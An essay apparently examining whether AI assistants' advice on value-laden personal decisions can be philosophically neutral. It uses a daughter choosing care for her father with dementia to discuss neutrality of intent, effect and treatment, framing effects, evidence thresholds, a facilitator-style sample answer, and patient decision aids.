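# Can AI advice on value-laden decisions be philosophically neutral?

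## What would it mean for advice to be neutral?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what to do about their marriages, faith, illnesses and parents. Many of these decisions are value-laden, meaning that the right answer depends on what matters and how much, as well as on facts. An adviser is philosophically neutral if it does not rely on or favour one side of a dispute about ethics, the good life or good reasoning. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an AI assistant can be neutral in this sense. They take most of their vocabulary from an older debate about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life.

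One case illustrates most of the distinctions. A woman's father has moderate dementia and has always said he wants to die at home. She sees three options: a care home (A), his own home with a paid carer (B), or her home (C). She asks an AI assistant what she should do.

She needs some information, such as what a carer costs where he lives and how dementia like his tends to progress. But two people could agree on all of that and still disagree about what she should do. One might think that a wish he formed while he was well, and held all his life, still binds the people who look after him. The other might think that how he feels now is what counts, and that if he is calm in a care home, he has lost nothing that still matters to him. Someone from a family where children take their parents in will find C close to obligatory. A friend who has watched her exhaust herself may think she should give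 more weight to her own life.

### The steps of an answer

A fluent reply runs its steps together, so it helps to pull them apart. A value could enter at any of these five.

1. Listing options. She named three, but there are others. A brother could take turns, she could move into her father's house, or she could try a carer for three months and decide afterwards. Whether "give up your job and live with him" makes the list depends on a view of what a parent may ask of a child. She may never weigh an option that nobody mentions.
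2. Raising considerations. His safety, his wish, the money and her job would come up in most replies. A religious duty to honour one's parents might not. To raise a consideration is to treat it as relevant, and people with different values disagree about relevance.
3. Calling some outcomes harms. Nearly everyone would call a fall in his kitchen a harm. It is less clear what to call four safe years in a place where he never wanted to be, if he no longer remembers the wish. And if she cuts back her career for C, some would describe a loss and others would describe what families do.
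4. Ordering and weighing. An assistant that opens with the risk of falls and reaches his wish in the fourth paragraph, after a "however", has given her a hint about which matters more. Even a plain list has a top.
5. Recommending, or not. The assistant can pick an option, or recommend conditionally ("if his earlier wish matters most to you, then B"), or leave the choice to her. Leaving it to her assumes that the choice is hers. Some families would say that it belongs to all the siblings together, or still to him.

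An assistant can steer her at any of the first four steps, even if it makes no recommendation at the last. People who worry about bias tend to look at the last step because a recommendation is easy to spot.

### Neutrality of intent, effect and treatment

In the debate about the state, neutrality is between conceptions of the good, which are people's views of what makes a life worth living. The American philosopher John Rawls, who is central to that debate, distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), he gave up on neutrality of effect as "undoubtedly impossible", because schools and other institutions bias the social climate whatever anyone intends.

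Unlike a state, an AI assistant cannot tax people, and they can stop using it whenever they like. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that the abstract principles of neutrality still apply to AI developers. That seems right for the definitions of neutrality, but the reasons for wanting it carry over less well, since some depend on what is special about states. One such reason is that it is unfair to make citizens pay taxes for benefits that only others want.

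In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten sketches policy-making in three parts: the intentions behind a policy, the policy itself and its likely effects. The sketch also fits advice, with the answer in place of the policy. Each kind of neutrality concerns a different part.

An adviser is neutral in intent (I) if it does not aim to promote one position over another. Patten notes that this can concern either the aim, which is the state of affairs someone wants to bring about, or the justification, which is their fundamental reason for acting. With an AI assistant, it is safest to look for the intent in its developer, who decides what to train and instruct the model to do.

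Patten objects that this test permits too much. Legislators might establish a state church because an official religion makes the government look more legitimate, without having any opinion on whether the church's teaching is true. This policy would favour one faith even though their reasons for it don't. Similarly, a developer could steer families towards care homes because it expects fewer lawsuits, without holding any view about old age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) includes a revised version of the principle, which also forbids promoting some people's conception of the good over others' as a means to a neutral end. That would rule out both the state church and the developer's steering.

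Neutrality of effect concerns E and requires that the advice leave no position better or worse placed than before. Patten distinguishes two ways a conception of the good can gain: it can win adherents or become easier to live by. Advice can produce either gain without the other. For example, a checklist for visiting care homes makes A easier to carry out even if it doesn't change the daughter's beliefs about her duties.

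Almost nothing passes this test. As Patten points out, basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, and few liberals think they owe those ways of life compensation. A related charge is that the liberal state favours individualistic lives because it ignores the social side of a person's good. Kymlicka (1989) argued in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* that this charge misreads liberal theory. Whatever its merits against the state, a similar charge can be made against an AI assistant, since it talks to the daughter alone and will tend to treat the matter as hers to settle.

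Neutrality of treatment concerns P, the answer itself. It requires giving each position the same quality of help and holding each to the same standard of scrutiny. Patten developed the idea because he found the other two unsatisfactory. In one of his examples, a state taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival way of life at 25%. This is unequal treatment, even if the state meant no slight and nobody changes how they live as a result. In another, a town opens a field to any team that signs up. The town treats softball players and cricketers equally because both have the same right to use the field, even if there are hundreds of softball players and too few cricketers for a game.

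Suppose an assistant gives the daughter a full paragraph on each option. It covers cost, safety and her father's wish for all three, and it is as frank about loneliness in care homes as about exhaustion with C. This treatment is neutral, or close to it, but its effects may still be uneven. The cost alone may rule out B for her. If she was already ashamed of considering a care home, a fair description of A could lead her to choose it. To keep the effects even, the assistant would have to guess at her leanings and argue harder for whichever option she seemed less likely to choose, so it would no longer be treating the options equally.

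Advice can also be neutral in intent but not in treatment. A developer may not want to favour any view of family, but its model may still write warmly about B and dutifully about C because the training text leaned that way. Freeman (2020), in *Democracy, Religion & Public Reason*, describes the same problem in law. A dress code that bans all headgear can have a neutral aim and still be unfair to members of minority religions for whom a head covering matters a great deal.

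Advice can have neutral effects by luck. If an assistant pushes A, but the daughter settled on C weeks ago and ignores it, no position gains or loses. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and critic of state neutrality, called this "by-product neutrality". He contrasted it with "principled neutrality", in which someone helps or hinders each side equally because equality is their aim (Iwasa 2010, *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*).

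*Neutrality, Political* sensibly points out that the kind of neutrality she should want depends on the deeper values behind the demand for it. If she fears manipulation, she should ask about intent. If she wants her family's tradition to get a fair hearing, she should ask about treatment. If someone worries that millions of people will drift towards the same view of old age because they all asked the same assistant, their concern is effect, and inspecting a single reply won't reassure them.

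### Value-free, neutral between some, neutral between all

Arguments about neutral advice often go wrong because people use "neutral" to mean three different things. They may mean that no value judgement went into the advice at any step. They may mean that it is neutral between particular positions, such as the view that her father's lifelong wish is still binding and the view that his present comfort should decide the matter. Or they may mean that it is neutral between all possible positions.

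An assistant could give those two views about her father equal help and equal scrutiny because its developer believes that a grown woman should make up her own mind about her family. That belief is a value, and not everybody shares it, so the advice is not value-free. But it is still neutral between the two views. Patten calls this kind of neutrality "downstream" because it follows from other values rather than standing above them. For example, the United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship. Its reason favors Sweden, but it is still neutral between Denmark and Norway.

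Downstream neutrality has limits, which come from the same values. Patten argues that the state owes no neutrality to conceptions of the good that would deny other people their self-determination. It has a weighty reason to be neutral towards the rest, but other considerations can outweigh that reason. Balint (2015), in *Identity Claims*, similarly argues that neutrality only makes sense in relation to a particular range of things. Even some perfectionists, who think that the state may promote good lives over bad ones, can accept a restricted version. In the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Steven Wall, the state should be neutral between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse than one another. By any of these standards, an assistant could treat the daughter's options evenhandedly without considering the idea that she should sell her father's house and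 stop visiting. But someone has to decide what falls within the range, and Rawls deliberately left his own term for it, "reasonable", vague.

Neutrality between all positions is much harder to make sense of, because one of those positions is that advisers ought not to be neutral. If a daughter believes that a good counsellor tells people their duty, an assistant that declines to tell her what her duty is isn't being neutral towards her view.

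A critic who finds a value judgement in the advice has refuted the claim that it is value-free, but has not yet shown that it favours some of the views the daughter is torn between over others. Similarly, a developer who shows that its assistant is fair to four views of what she owes her father has not shown that it is fair to a fifth.

### Neutrality by degrees, and political balance

Raz attacked neutrality as an ideal for the state, but he also wrote that it "can be a matter of degree", and Fisher and colleagues build their proposal on that remark. They think developers can't achieve complete political neutrality but can approximate it, and they describe four ways to do so in a single reply. In the daughter's case, the assistant could refuse to answer, give a harmless related fact such as how common dementia is, lay out every reasonable view, or take a side and label its answer as one-sided.

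Each approach has drawbacks. Dai and Xiao report that Fisher and colleagues evaluated nine language models on 7,314 political queries, and that refusal scored 100% on safety but poorly on usefulness. Presenting the range of reasonable views did well on fairness but risks overwhelming the reader. These trade-offs fit Balint's description of neutrality as an ideal that is "unrealisable yet still action-guiding".

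Measuring degrees of neutrality requires a scale, and the obvious one, distance from the middle, fails. In Iwasa's example, two citizens want different amounts of some good, −4 and 6. The state can supply 1, which is five away from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, that amount favours the third citizen, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Supplying 1,000 would make the distances nearly equal in proportion (1,004, 994 and 999), but nobody wants 1,000. An assistant does something similar when it gives a reply so general that it serves every position equally badly. Neutrality of treatment is easier to measure, at least roughly, by counting the objections an answer raises against A and against C and checking whether it asks for the same evidence on both.

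Political balance is narrower than philosophical neutrality. Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as impartiality, "not favoring some political viewpoints over others". The daughter's question hardly tests this, since no party campaigns for B over C. If an assistant told her to put her own wellbeing first, neither left nor right would have much to object to, but the assistant would be siding with one view of what children owe their parents against another with a very long history. Advice can also be philosophically neutral without being politically balanced. If she asked who ought to pay for the carer, an assistant could treat rival theories of justice fairly and then draw all its examples from one party's programme.

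### The two opposing views

Critics hold that no answer to the daughter can be neutral. An assistant draws on some view of a good old age and of what a daughter owes when it chooses which options to list, which considerations to raise and which outcomes to call harms, and declining to recommend an option does not undo that. These critics also argue that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. Raz added that whether an act counts as neutral depends on the baseline one measures from, and that there is no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. Iwasa, writing about politics, concludes that we should stop asking how to be neutral and argue instead about which goods to seek. Critics of AI advice who follow him would want developers to defend openly the values in their assistant's answers.

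Defenders reply that an assistant can be neutral between the positions a person is considering without being free of values, so the critics have refuted a claim that defenders don't need to make. They want the assistant to be a facilitator, an adviser who helps a person reach their own judgement without recommending one. It can state each view of her father's wish in terms that people who hold it would accept, challenge each view equally hard, point out an option she has missed, and ask which considerations matter to her. Defenders can openly admit that values underlie this approach. If an answer falls short of neutrality, they would correct it and keep neutrality as the aim.

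## Why do critics say that all advice takes a position?

Critics give five main arguments that advice cannot be neutral. Philosophers, economists and psychologists first made most of them about states, laboratories and company cafeterias, and people now apply them to AI. For example, Joshua-Paul Rebelo, the founder of a Christian AI assistant, writes in AI and Faith's *The Impossibility of Neutral Wisdom* that "there is no counsel without conviction".

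Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* separates two ways neutrality could be impossible. It could be infeasible, because whoever is in charge will promote something contestable, or incoherent, because the ideal contradicts itself. The arguments about selection, presentation, evidence and baselines are mostly about feasibility. The argument about foundations is about coherence and is the hardest to answer.

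### Selection

An answer can mention only some of the possible considerations. The daughter's assistant could bring up falls, loneliness, the price of a carer, her bad back, her father's church, the inheritance and many other things, but it will mention perhaps ten. It needs some standard of relevance to choose them, and that standard varies with people's values. Critics conclude that the answer relies on somebody's values even before the assistant weighs the considerations.

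Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, considered a similar argument about science: scientists have to choose which problems to study, and that choice expresses a value. Rudner called such arguments "utterly too frail". Scientists' standard answer was that choosing a problem comes before the science, so values can guide the choice without affecting the results. This answer doesn't help an adviser much, because deciding which considerations to raise is a large part of what the daughter asked for, so it doesn't come before the advice.

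The selection argument therefore shows that advice is not value-free. It also rules out neutrality between all positions, because no reply could cover them all. But it may not rule out neutrality between the views she is torn between. An assistant could find out which reasons each view's holders consider strongest, then give three for each view. Its developer would have to believe that people are good judges of what matters to their own view. That belief is a value, but it doesn't favour her home over a care home.

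Still, "even" can mean more than one thing. Suppose there are eight serious considerations in favour of her home, four in favour of a care home, and room for six. Giving three for each takes equal space, but it drops five of the eight and only one of the four. Giving four and two keeps half of each list, but makes one option look twice as well supported. The assistant has to choose between these splits, and neither is obviously right. Both are much more even than giving all six to one option, though, so neutrality of treatment is imprecise but not impossible. She can also ask what the assistant left out, although she is unlikely to ask about something that has never occurred to her. Researchers would have to measure whether assistants regularly leave out some views more than others, because the selection argument can't settle that.

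### Presentation

An assistant has to present whatever it includes in some order and in some words. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) gives the classic example of a company cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food influences what people take. She can arrange it to make customers better off, to make them as obese as possible, or at random, but she has to put it in some order. Sunstein and others call this kind of design "choice architecture". In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein makes the same point about the internet, writing that "No website lacks a design."

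Starting points can matter a great deal. Thaler and Sunstein cite research by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea on American workplace savings plans. When employers enrolled new staff automatically and let them opt out, initial enrolment was 86%, against 49% when staff had to fill in a form to join. Employers who make everyone choose still influence enrolment, because forced choice also raised it above the opt-in level, though by less than automatic enrolment did. Forced choice also burdens employees who would rather not decide.

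Wording can do as much. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes:

- Under A, 200 people will be saved. 72% chose this.
- Under B, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. 28% chose this.

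Another group of 155 read the same story with different descriptions:

- Under C, 400 people will die. 22% chose this.
- Under D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. 78% chose this.

A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Describing the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved cut support for the certain option by 50 percentage points. People tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and accept it when they think about losses, and the wording determines which they think about.

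Every presentation has an order, a starting point and a wording. These affect what people choose, so every presentation pushes some people towards some option. This is a strong argument against neutrality of effect. If three in ten people in her father's condition had a fall within a year of staying at home, an assistant could report that number or say that seven in ten did not fall. Both statements are true, but she might act differently depending on which one she was given.

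The argument is weaker against neutrality of intent. Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* quotes the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who concede that a persuader may succeed through a soft smile or an air of authority. They argue that even if all rational persuasion shaped choices to some degree, offering facts and valid arguments would still differ from exploiting someone's inattention or fear of loss. A developer who tells an assistant to describe care homes in terms of losses because losses frighten people has a different aim from one who had to choose some wording and chose the plainest.

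Neutrality of treatment is also still possible, though it takes some work. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would want a cafeteria to arrange its food in random order, but they assume that the director knows what is good for her customers. She may know this about fruit and desserts, but people disagree about what is good in a value-laden decision, which makes random order much more attractive. If an assistant shuffles the three options for each person who asks, no option benefits on average from its place in the list, although each person still sees only one order.

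An assistant could also give both wordings, telling her that three in ten fall and seven in ten don't. This probably helps, but it won't remove the effect of wording entirely. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested rival framings of two policy issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and found that competition between frames "alters but does not eliminate" their influence. The quality of a frame also mattered more than how often people heard it, so an assistant can't equalize the effects just by giving each side the same number of sentences.

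Some presentations are better than others by a standard that everyone accepts. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, people made two choices about money at the same time, and 73% picked a combination that was worse, whatever happened, than another they could have picked. When the researchers added up the amounts and showed the combinations directly, all 86 people in a new group picked the better one. An assistant can do this kind of adding up for the daughter without favouring any view of what she owes her father, but it can't use arithmetic to decide whether to begin with his wish or with her job.

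### Evidence

Even the factual parts of an answer may depend on values. Rudner thought he had a much better argument for this than the one about choosing problems, and it runs as follows:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to make a mistake.
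4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

In his example, we should demand much more evidence for the claim that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than for the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

An adviser faces the same problem. Suppose the evidence makes it 60% likely that the father would settle into a care home within a few months, and the assistant must decide whether to tell his daughter that he will. If *a* is how bad it would be to state a claim that turns out false, and *b* is how bad it would be to withhold one that turns out true, the assistant should state the claim when its probability is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Someone who thinks the father's misery in a care home would be four times as bad as his daughter needlessly giving up her job would require a probability above 80%. Someone who thinks her sacrifice would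 be four times as bad as his misery would require only a probability above 20%. At 60%, they disagree about whether to state what looks like a plain fact because they disagree about the values at issue in her decision.

This shows that advice isn't value-free, and also that the threshold for stating something as fact can favour one side of a dispute. People who worry only about slanted opinions would miss that effect.

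The obvious reply is that the assistant can tell her that her father is 60% likely to settle in and let her decide what to do with that. Rudner anticipated this reply and argued that reporting a probability of 60% still requires a value judgement, because it means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 60%. He may be right in principle, but far less is at stake. If an assistant says 60% when the evidence supports 55%, it misleads her much less than if it says that her father will settle in.

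Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but she revives his conclusion for people who advise policymakers. She does this by broadening his assumption about how scientists must communicate their results. Her argument seems to fit AI advice well. Readers don't want a probability distribution for every sentence, so an assistant will write "usually" or "there is some risk", and someone has judged how much evidence each phrase needs.

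The philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who has developed Rudner's argument further, lets values help decide how much evidence is enough but doesn't let them stand in for evidence. Defenders of neutrality can use this distinction. It allows an assistant to require more proof before reassuring the daughter about a dangerous drug, but not to play down the risk of falls because it favors families living together. Neutrality of treatment similarly requires the same standard of proof for convenient and inconvenient claims about each option. Choosing a single standard still treats the errors on both sides as about equally bad, which someone could dispute, but the dispute matters less if the assistant reports the uncertainty.

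### Baselines

Suppose the daughter is leaning towards taking her father in, and an accurate table of costs leads her to look at care homes. Whether the table favoured care homes depends on the comparison. It did compared with what she would have done if she had asked nobody. But if the comparison is with what she would have done had she already known the costs, the table changed nothing, and leaving it out would have favoured taking him in.

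Critics generalise from cases like this. Advice is neutral in effect only if it leaves each position as likely to be accepted as it would otherwise have been. But "otherwise" has several possible meanings, which can conflict on whether the advice is neutral, and there is no neutral way to choose between them. So nobody can establish that a piece of advice is neutral in effect.

Iwasa takes the argument from Joseph Raz, who used the example of Uruguay during a war between Somalia and Ethiopia. In the example, Uruguay has no commercial ties to either country but could supply something that is useful to both and scarce in only one. If withholding the goods hinders the country that lacks them, Uruguay has to start supplying that country to be neutral. But sending one side militarily useful goods after the fighting has started would breach neutrality as ordinarily understood. Iwasa concludes that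 helping and not helping can each be neutral or non-neutral.

The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that Uruguay hinders nobody by staying out, because neither country had rationally expected supplies from it when they went to war. Iwasa objects that rational expectations vary with people's assumptions. For advice, Sadurski's reply works fairly well on matters like cost, since anyone who asks about care for a parent can expect an ordinary answer to include a cost table. It works less well when an assistant brings up the asker's own wellbeing, which some people would expect from any decent adviser and others would find odd when they had asked about their father.

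Raz also distinguished narrow neutrality, which covers only the things that the parties want because of their conflict, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to it. Supplying weapons to one side breaches both kinds, while continuing to supply food breaches only comprehensive neutrality. Raz thought that a state would need comprehensive neutrality, because people use the whole of their lives to pursue their idea of the good. Sadurski thought that some conflicts were local enough for the narrow kind, though Iwasa complains that Sadurski gave no concrete example of a state achieving it. Advice about one decision seems a better candidate for narrow neutrality than a state does. An assistant that explains the father's pension may make some options easier than others, but it isn't arguing for any of them, as it would be if it gave a one-sided list of arguments.

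The baseline argument is also a problem for critics. If every baseline is as good as any other, nobody can establish that the cost table was biased in its effect either. A critic who claims that AI advice pushes families towards care homes has to defend a baseline.

The argument also doesn't affect the other kinds of neutrality. Patten defines neutrality of effect relative to "an appropriate baseline", but his neutrality of treatment depends on what each side is given. A philanthropist can give two projects equal amounts of money without working out how well each would have done on its own. Equal treatment can still be unfair. In an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore, two children ask their father to take their side in a quarrel, and he knows that the older one will win whether he stays out or gives them equal help. Critics use cases like this to argue that silence takes a side,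 but Raz took this one to show that neutrality and fairness are different, since the father may be neutral and still treat the younger child unfairly.

Iwasa reads Raz as holding that we can't even approximate neutrality. This is hard to reconcile with Raz's remark that people can deviate from complete neutrality "to a greater or lesser extent", and the relevant section of *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) has the more modest title "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". Degrees are also easier to measure than the baseline argument suggests. Switching between "200 saved" and "400 will die" moved 50 people in every 100, and we can see that without deciding which wording is neutral. Similarly, if swapping the options in one assistant's answer moves 5 people in 100, and swapping them in another's moves 30, then the order of the options has less influence in the first case, whatever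 baseline one prefers.

### Foundations

Someone might want neutral advice because they think that people should run their own lives, that we should tolerate ways of life we dislike, or that everyone's convictions deserve equal respect. Each of these is a value that some moral and religious traditions reject or rank low, so anyone who asks for neutrality has already taken a side. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry making the same point: "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification."

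Liberal philosophers have faced this charge for decades. Thomas Nagel made it against John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society or their idea of a good life. Nagel thought it relied on an unstated individualistic ideal, on which the best thing anyone can wish for is to follow their own path unimpeded. Perfectionists go further and reject neutrality as a goal. Wall's *The legacy of Joseph Raz* describes how Raz combined perfectionism with liberalism. Raz prized autonomy but rejected state neutrality, so valuing people's freedom to choose doesn't commit anyone to being neutral.

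Among AI researchers, Fisher and colleagues argue that the concept of political neutrality itself affirms values such as tolerance and civility. On personal advice, Rebelo argues that an assistant puts autonomy above obligation if it consistently treats the choice between a career and family obligations as a matter of personal preference. A Confucian or a Thomist (a follower of the Catholic philosopher Thomas Aquinas) would find that slanted. Most users never ask for a particular tradition, so the assistant's default shapes most of the advice people get. Thaler and Sunstein observed that defaults in general can seem so natural that most people don't see their effects.

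Defenders of neutrality usually reply that it can rest on other values, as it does in Patten's downstream account, without claiming to be value-free. This answers the charge of incoherence but limits the scope of neutrality. *Neutrality, Political* notes that a principle based on equality or autonomy "cannot require us to be neutral about all values". Such a principle depends on a distinction between principles of right, which settle what people may do and who gets to decide, and conceptions of the good, which people then choose between.

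How much this matters depends on what the daughter's family disagrees about. Suppose she and her brother agree that the decision is hers, but disagree about whether she is still bound by a promise to a man who no longer remembers it. An assistant that respects her autonomy can treat both answers equally fairly. But suppose her brother thinks the family has to decide together. The assistant can describe his view and his reasons accurately, but if it then asks her which considerations matter most to her, it has acted as though he were wrong. In this case, the foundation argument shows that the advice not only rests on values but also favours one side of the dispute, which better wording can't fix.

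Rebelo proposes that assistants declare their commitments, as a rabbi or a Stoic mentor does, and that people consult several and compare. That would let users see where the advice comes from. He argues that this openness treats the person asking as "an adult capable of critical engagement", who can accept what resonates and push back on the rest. But the brother could object to that too, since it still leaves his sister to choose for herself.

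## What is the case for an assistant as an evenhanded facilitator?

Defenders of neutral advice can accept most of the critics' points and still want an assistant to act as a facilitator. A facilitator can have values as long as it shares some common ground with the person it serves and is fair to the positions that person is choosing between. A divorce mediator works roughly this way. She values compromise, but both spouses can use her if they both want to settle and she doesn't side with either.

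There are also good reasons to prefer a facilitator to an adviser who picks the best option. The daughter deciding where her father should live knows things an assistant doesn't, such as how he behaves in the evenings and whether her marriage could survive his moving in. She will have to live with the result and defend it to her brother, which is easier if she understands her own reasons. And if a developer has a mistaken view of what children owe their parents, an assistant that makes recommendations could pass that mistake on to every family that asks. A facilitator would do less damage, because each family would also hear the objections to the developer's view.

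### Rules for arguing across disagreement

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman wanted citizens with different ideals to be able to argue about power on equal terms. In *Political Liberalisms* (1994), he restates his rule that nobody may use an argument that requires them to claim that they are superior to their fellow citizens, or that their conception of the good is superior to others'. He adds a principle of "conversational constraint", which says that citizens may offer a reason in public only if they believe others could find it reasonable while still disagreeing with them about the meaning of life.

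This rule would bar an assistant from telling the daughter that she should take her father in because family devotion is nobler than a career. It could still explain why many people think so. But the rule should bind only the assistant. Ackerman wrote it for citizens justifying political power to one another, whereas the daughter may have to decide which of two lives is better and needs to be free to do so.

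Ackerman prefers his rule to Rawls's original position because his rule demands less of people. Rawls asks them to imagine that they don't know their own ideals, while Ackerman lets them keep their ideals and add one more role to those they have in their families, jobs and churches. This suits advice well, since a Catholic daughter shouldn't have to pretend she has no religion to get an assistant's help.

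The philosopher Charles Larmore proposed a procedure for people who disagree but want to keep talking. Each sets aside the disputed belief and reasons from premises they both accept, to settle the dispute or, failing that, to bypass it. Suppose the daughter thinks her father's wish is still binding, and her brother thinks it lapsed when their father forgot it. They may both believe that he shouldn't be frightened, that his savings have to last and that neither of them should do all the work. From these premises, they could agree on a carer in his own house without settling whether the wish still binds them. The daughter would want this because of the wish, and her brother could accept it because familiar rooms keep their father calm.

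Sometimes people share too little common ground to retreat to. *Should Political Liberals Uphold Universal Values?* points out that Larmore and Rawls both look for a moral basis that all citizens can share, but also start from the fact that people disagree about the moral issues that shape their lives. Retreating to common ground also needs a moral basis of its own. In *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, Larmore (1999) finds that basis in respect for persons, so someone who rejects it has less reason to retreat.

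An assistant has an advantage over a state because it mainly needs premises that one person accepts, and it can ask her what they are, whereas a state needs premises that millions of citizens share. If she is an observant Muslim, the assistant can reason from what Islam teaches about parents without claiming that the teaching is true. But it may be too agreeable to test her premises, so it would have to press her as hard as it would press someone with the opposite view.

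Roger Pielke, a political scientist who studies how experts advise governments, is more concerned with where the options come from. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* contrasts the "issue advocate", who tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome, with the "honest broker", who tries to clarify or widen it. His example of a broker is a travel website like Expedia, which shows people what they could do, not what they should do. In another of his comparisons, described in an American Scientist book review, a visitor asks where to eat. An advocate tries to send the visitor to a favourite restaurant, while a broker provides information on all the restaurants.

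Pielke also warns against "stealth" advocates, who disguise their advocacy as science. An assistant that compared the daughter's options only on safety and cost would come close to stealth advocacy, because the comparison would look factual but omit her father's wish. Pielke thinks brokering is difficult for any one person, since everyone has biases and few people know everything relevant to an issue, so he would rather leave it to committees. It is reasonable to have the same worry about relying on a single AI model. Developers could partly address it by asking people from several traditions to criticise the model's answers before release.

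### A facilitator's answer to the daughter

An assistant that followed these models might answer the daughter as follows. The figures are invented, and the four views are in random order.

> You've mentioned a care home, a carer in his house, and your own house. There are at least two more options. You could try a carer for three months before deciding on anything permanent, or your brother could have him for part of the year.
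>
> About three in ten people in his condition who stay at home have a fall within a year, and about seven in ten don't. A live-in carer near him costs slightly more than a good care home. He has roughly a 60% chance of settling into a care home within a few months, but that figure is based on other people, and you know your father.
>
> People who have thought hard about this disagree about what should decide it.
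>
> - Some think the wish he formed while he was well still binds you. But he formed it without knowing what this illness would be like.
> - Some think your own life should count as much as his. But you may be able to go back to work later, when you can no longer look after him.
> - Some think what counts is how he feels now. But that seems to mean you can break a promise to anyone who forgets it.
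> - Some think children should take their parents in. But an exhausted daughter may look after him less well than a paid carer would.
>
> What does he say now when you ask him where he wants to live? And which of those four views would you find it hardest to go against?
>
> If his earlier wish matters most to you, a carer in his house fits it best. If his comfort now matters most, you could learn a lot from a two-week stay in a care home. If you think you should take him in, we could work out how to share the load. If you need to protect your own life, a care home or a carer could do that, though you'd probably have more to organise with a carer.

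The parties here are the people who hold any of the four views, her brother (who thinks the family should decide together), and anyone who thinks a good counsellor tells people their duty.

| What the assistant does | Would all the parties accept it? |
|---|---|
| Gives the risk of a fall both ways and admits what it doesn't know | Yes |
| Adds two options | Mostly, though someone who thinks she must take him in may see a trial period as putting off a duty |
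| Gives one reason for each view and one against | Mostly, though a believer may object that "some think" turns a commandment into an opinion |
| Asks what her father wants now | No. If his earlier wish is binding, his answer today shouldn't change anything |
| Asks which view she would find it hardest to go against | No. Her brother thinks this isn't hers alone to settle |
| Links options to what "matters most to you" | No. A duty to a parent may hold whether or not it matters to her |
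| Doesn't recommend an option overall | No. Some people think a counsellor who sees her duty should tell her |

Better wording would resolve some of these disputes, though not the one about recommending. The assistant could write "if his earlier wish still binds you", which allows for duties that don't depend on what she cares about. It could suggest that she and her brother read the answer together.

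The daughter may not mind any of this. If she already believes that the decision is hers, she and the assistant share the common ground it needs. The case is weaker for her father and brother, who will also have to live with the result but didn't ask the assistant anything.

### Patient decision aids

Doctors and researchers have tested this kind of help on a large scale with patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites for people facing a medical choice that depends on what they value, such as whether to have a joint replaced. Stacey and Volk (2021) explain in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration* that an aid should at least describe the condition, state the decision, give the options with their benefits and harms, and help patients work out which benefits and harms matter most to them. Some aids also include probabilities or other patients'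 stories. The aids don't recommend one option over another, according to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*.

Many aids include exercises for clarifying values, and *Features of Computer-Based Decision Aids* compares two kinds. In a weighting exercise, the patient scores each outcome from 1 to 10, which doesn't help much if she gives everything a 9. In a trade-off exercise, she ranks the outcomes from most to least important, so she can't rate them all equally. The reviewers found that trade-off exercises improved the quality of decisions. The daughter could rank her father's wish, his safety, his savings and her job this way. But someone who thinks a promise is binding might refuse to rank it against savings, so even this exercise depends on the assumption that values can be ranked against each other.

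Values clarification exercises seem to have a small effect. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) pooled 11 trials and found that the share of people whose decisions conflicted with their stated values was 4 percentage points lower with the exercises. People may not notice the benefit. In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) found that an exercise helped patients make choices that fit their values but didn't make them feel clearer about those values. If the same is true of AI assistants, asking users whether a conversation clarified their values won't reveal much about whether it helped them choose in line with those values.

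Researchers knew by 2003 that decision aids could change what patients chose. When patients learned about alternatives to surgery, fewer had hysterectomies or operations for herniated discs. People also worried that developers working without common standards could present biased information. Volunteers therefore founded the IPDAS Collaboration, and more than 100 people from 14 countries agreed on a checklist of 74 items. The collaboration later proposed a much shorter set, with six criteria to qualify as a decision aid, six for certification, and four more for aids about screening. Since 2016, Washington State has used these criteria to certify aids, and clinicians who use certified aids get extra legal protection.

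The drop in operations means that the aids were not neutral in effect. Stacey and Volk report that researchers nevertheless judged such changes to be good when the aids were unbiased and the changes addressed variations in clinical practice. The standards require balance, which is closer to neutrality of treatment. However, *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* says that the guidelines barely explain what makes a presentation balanced or how to check whether it is. Developers of AI assistants therefore won't find a ready-made definition in medicine.

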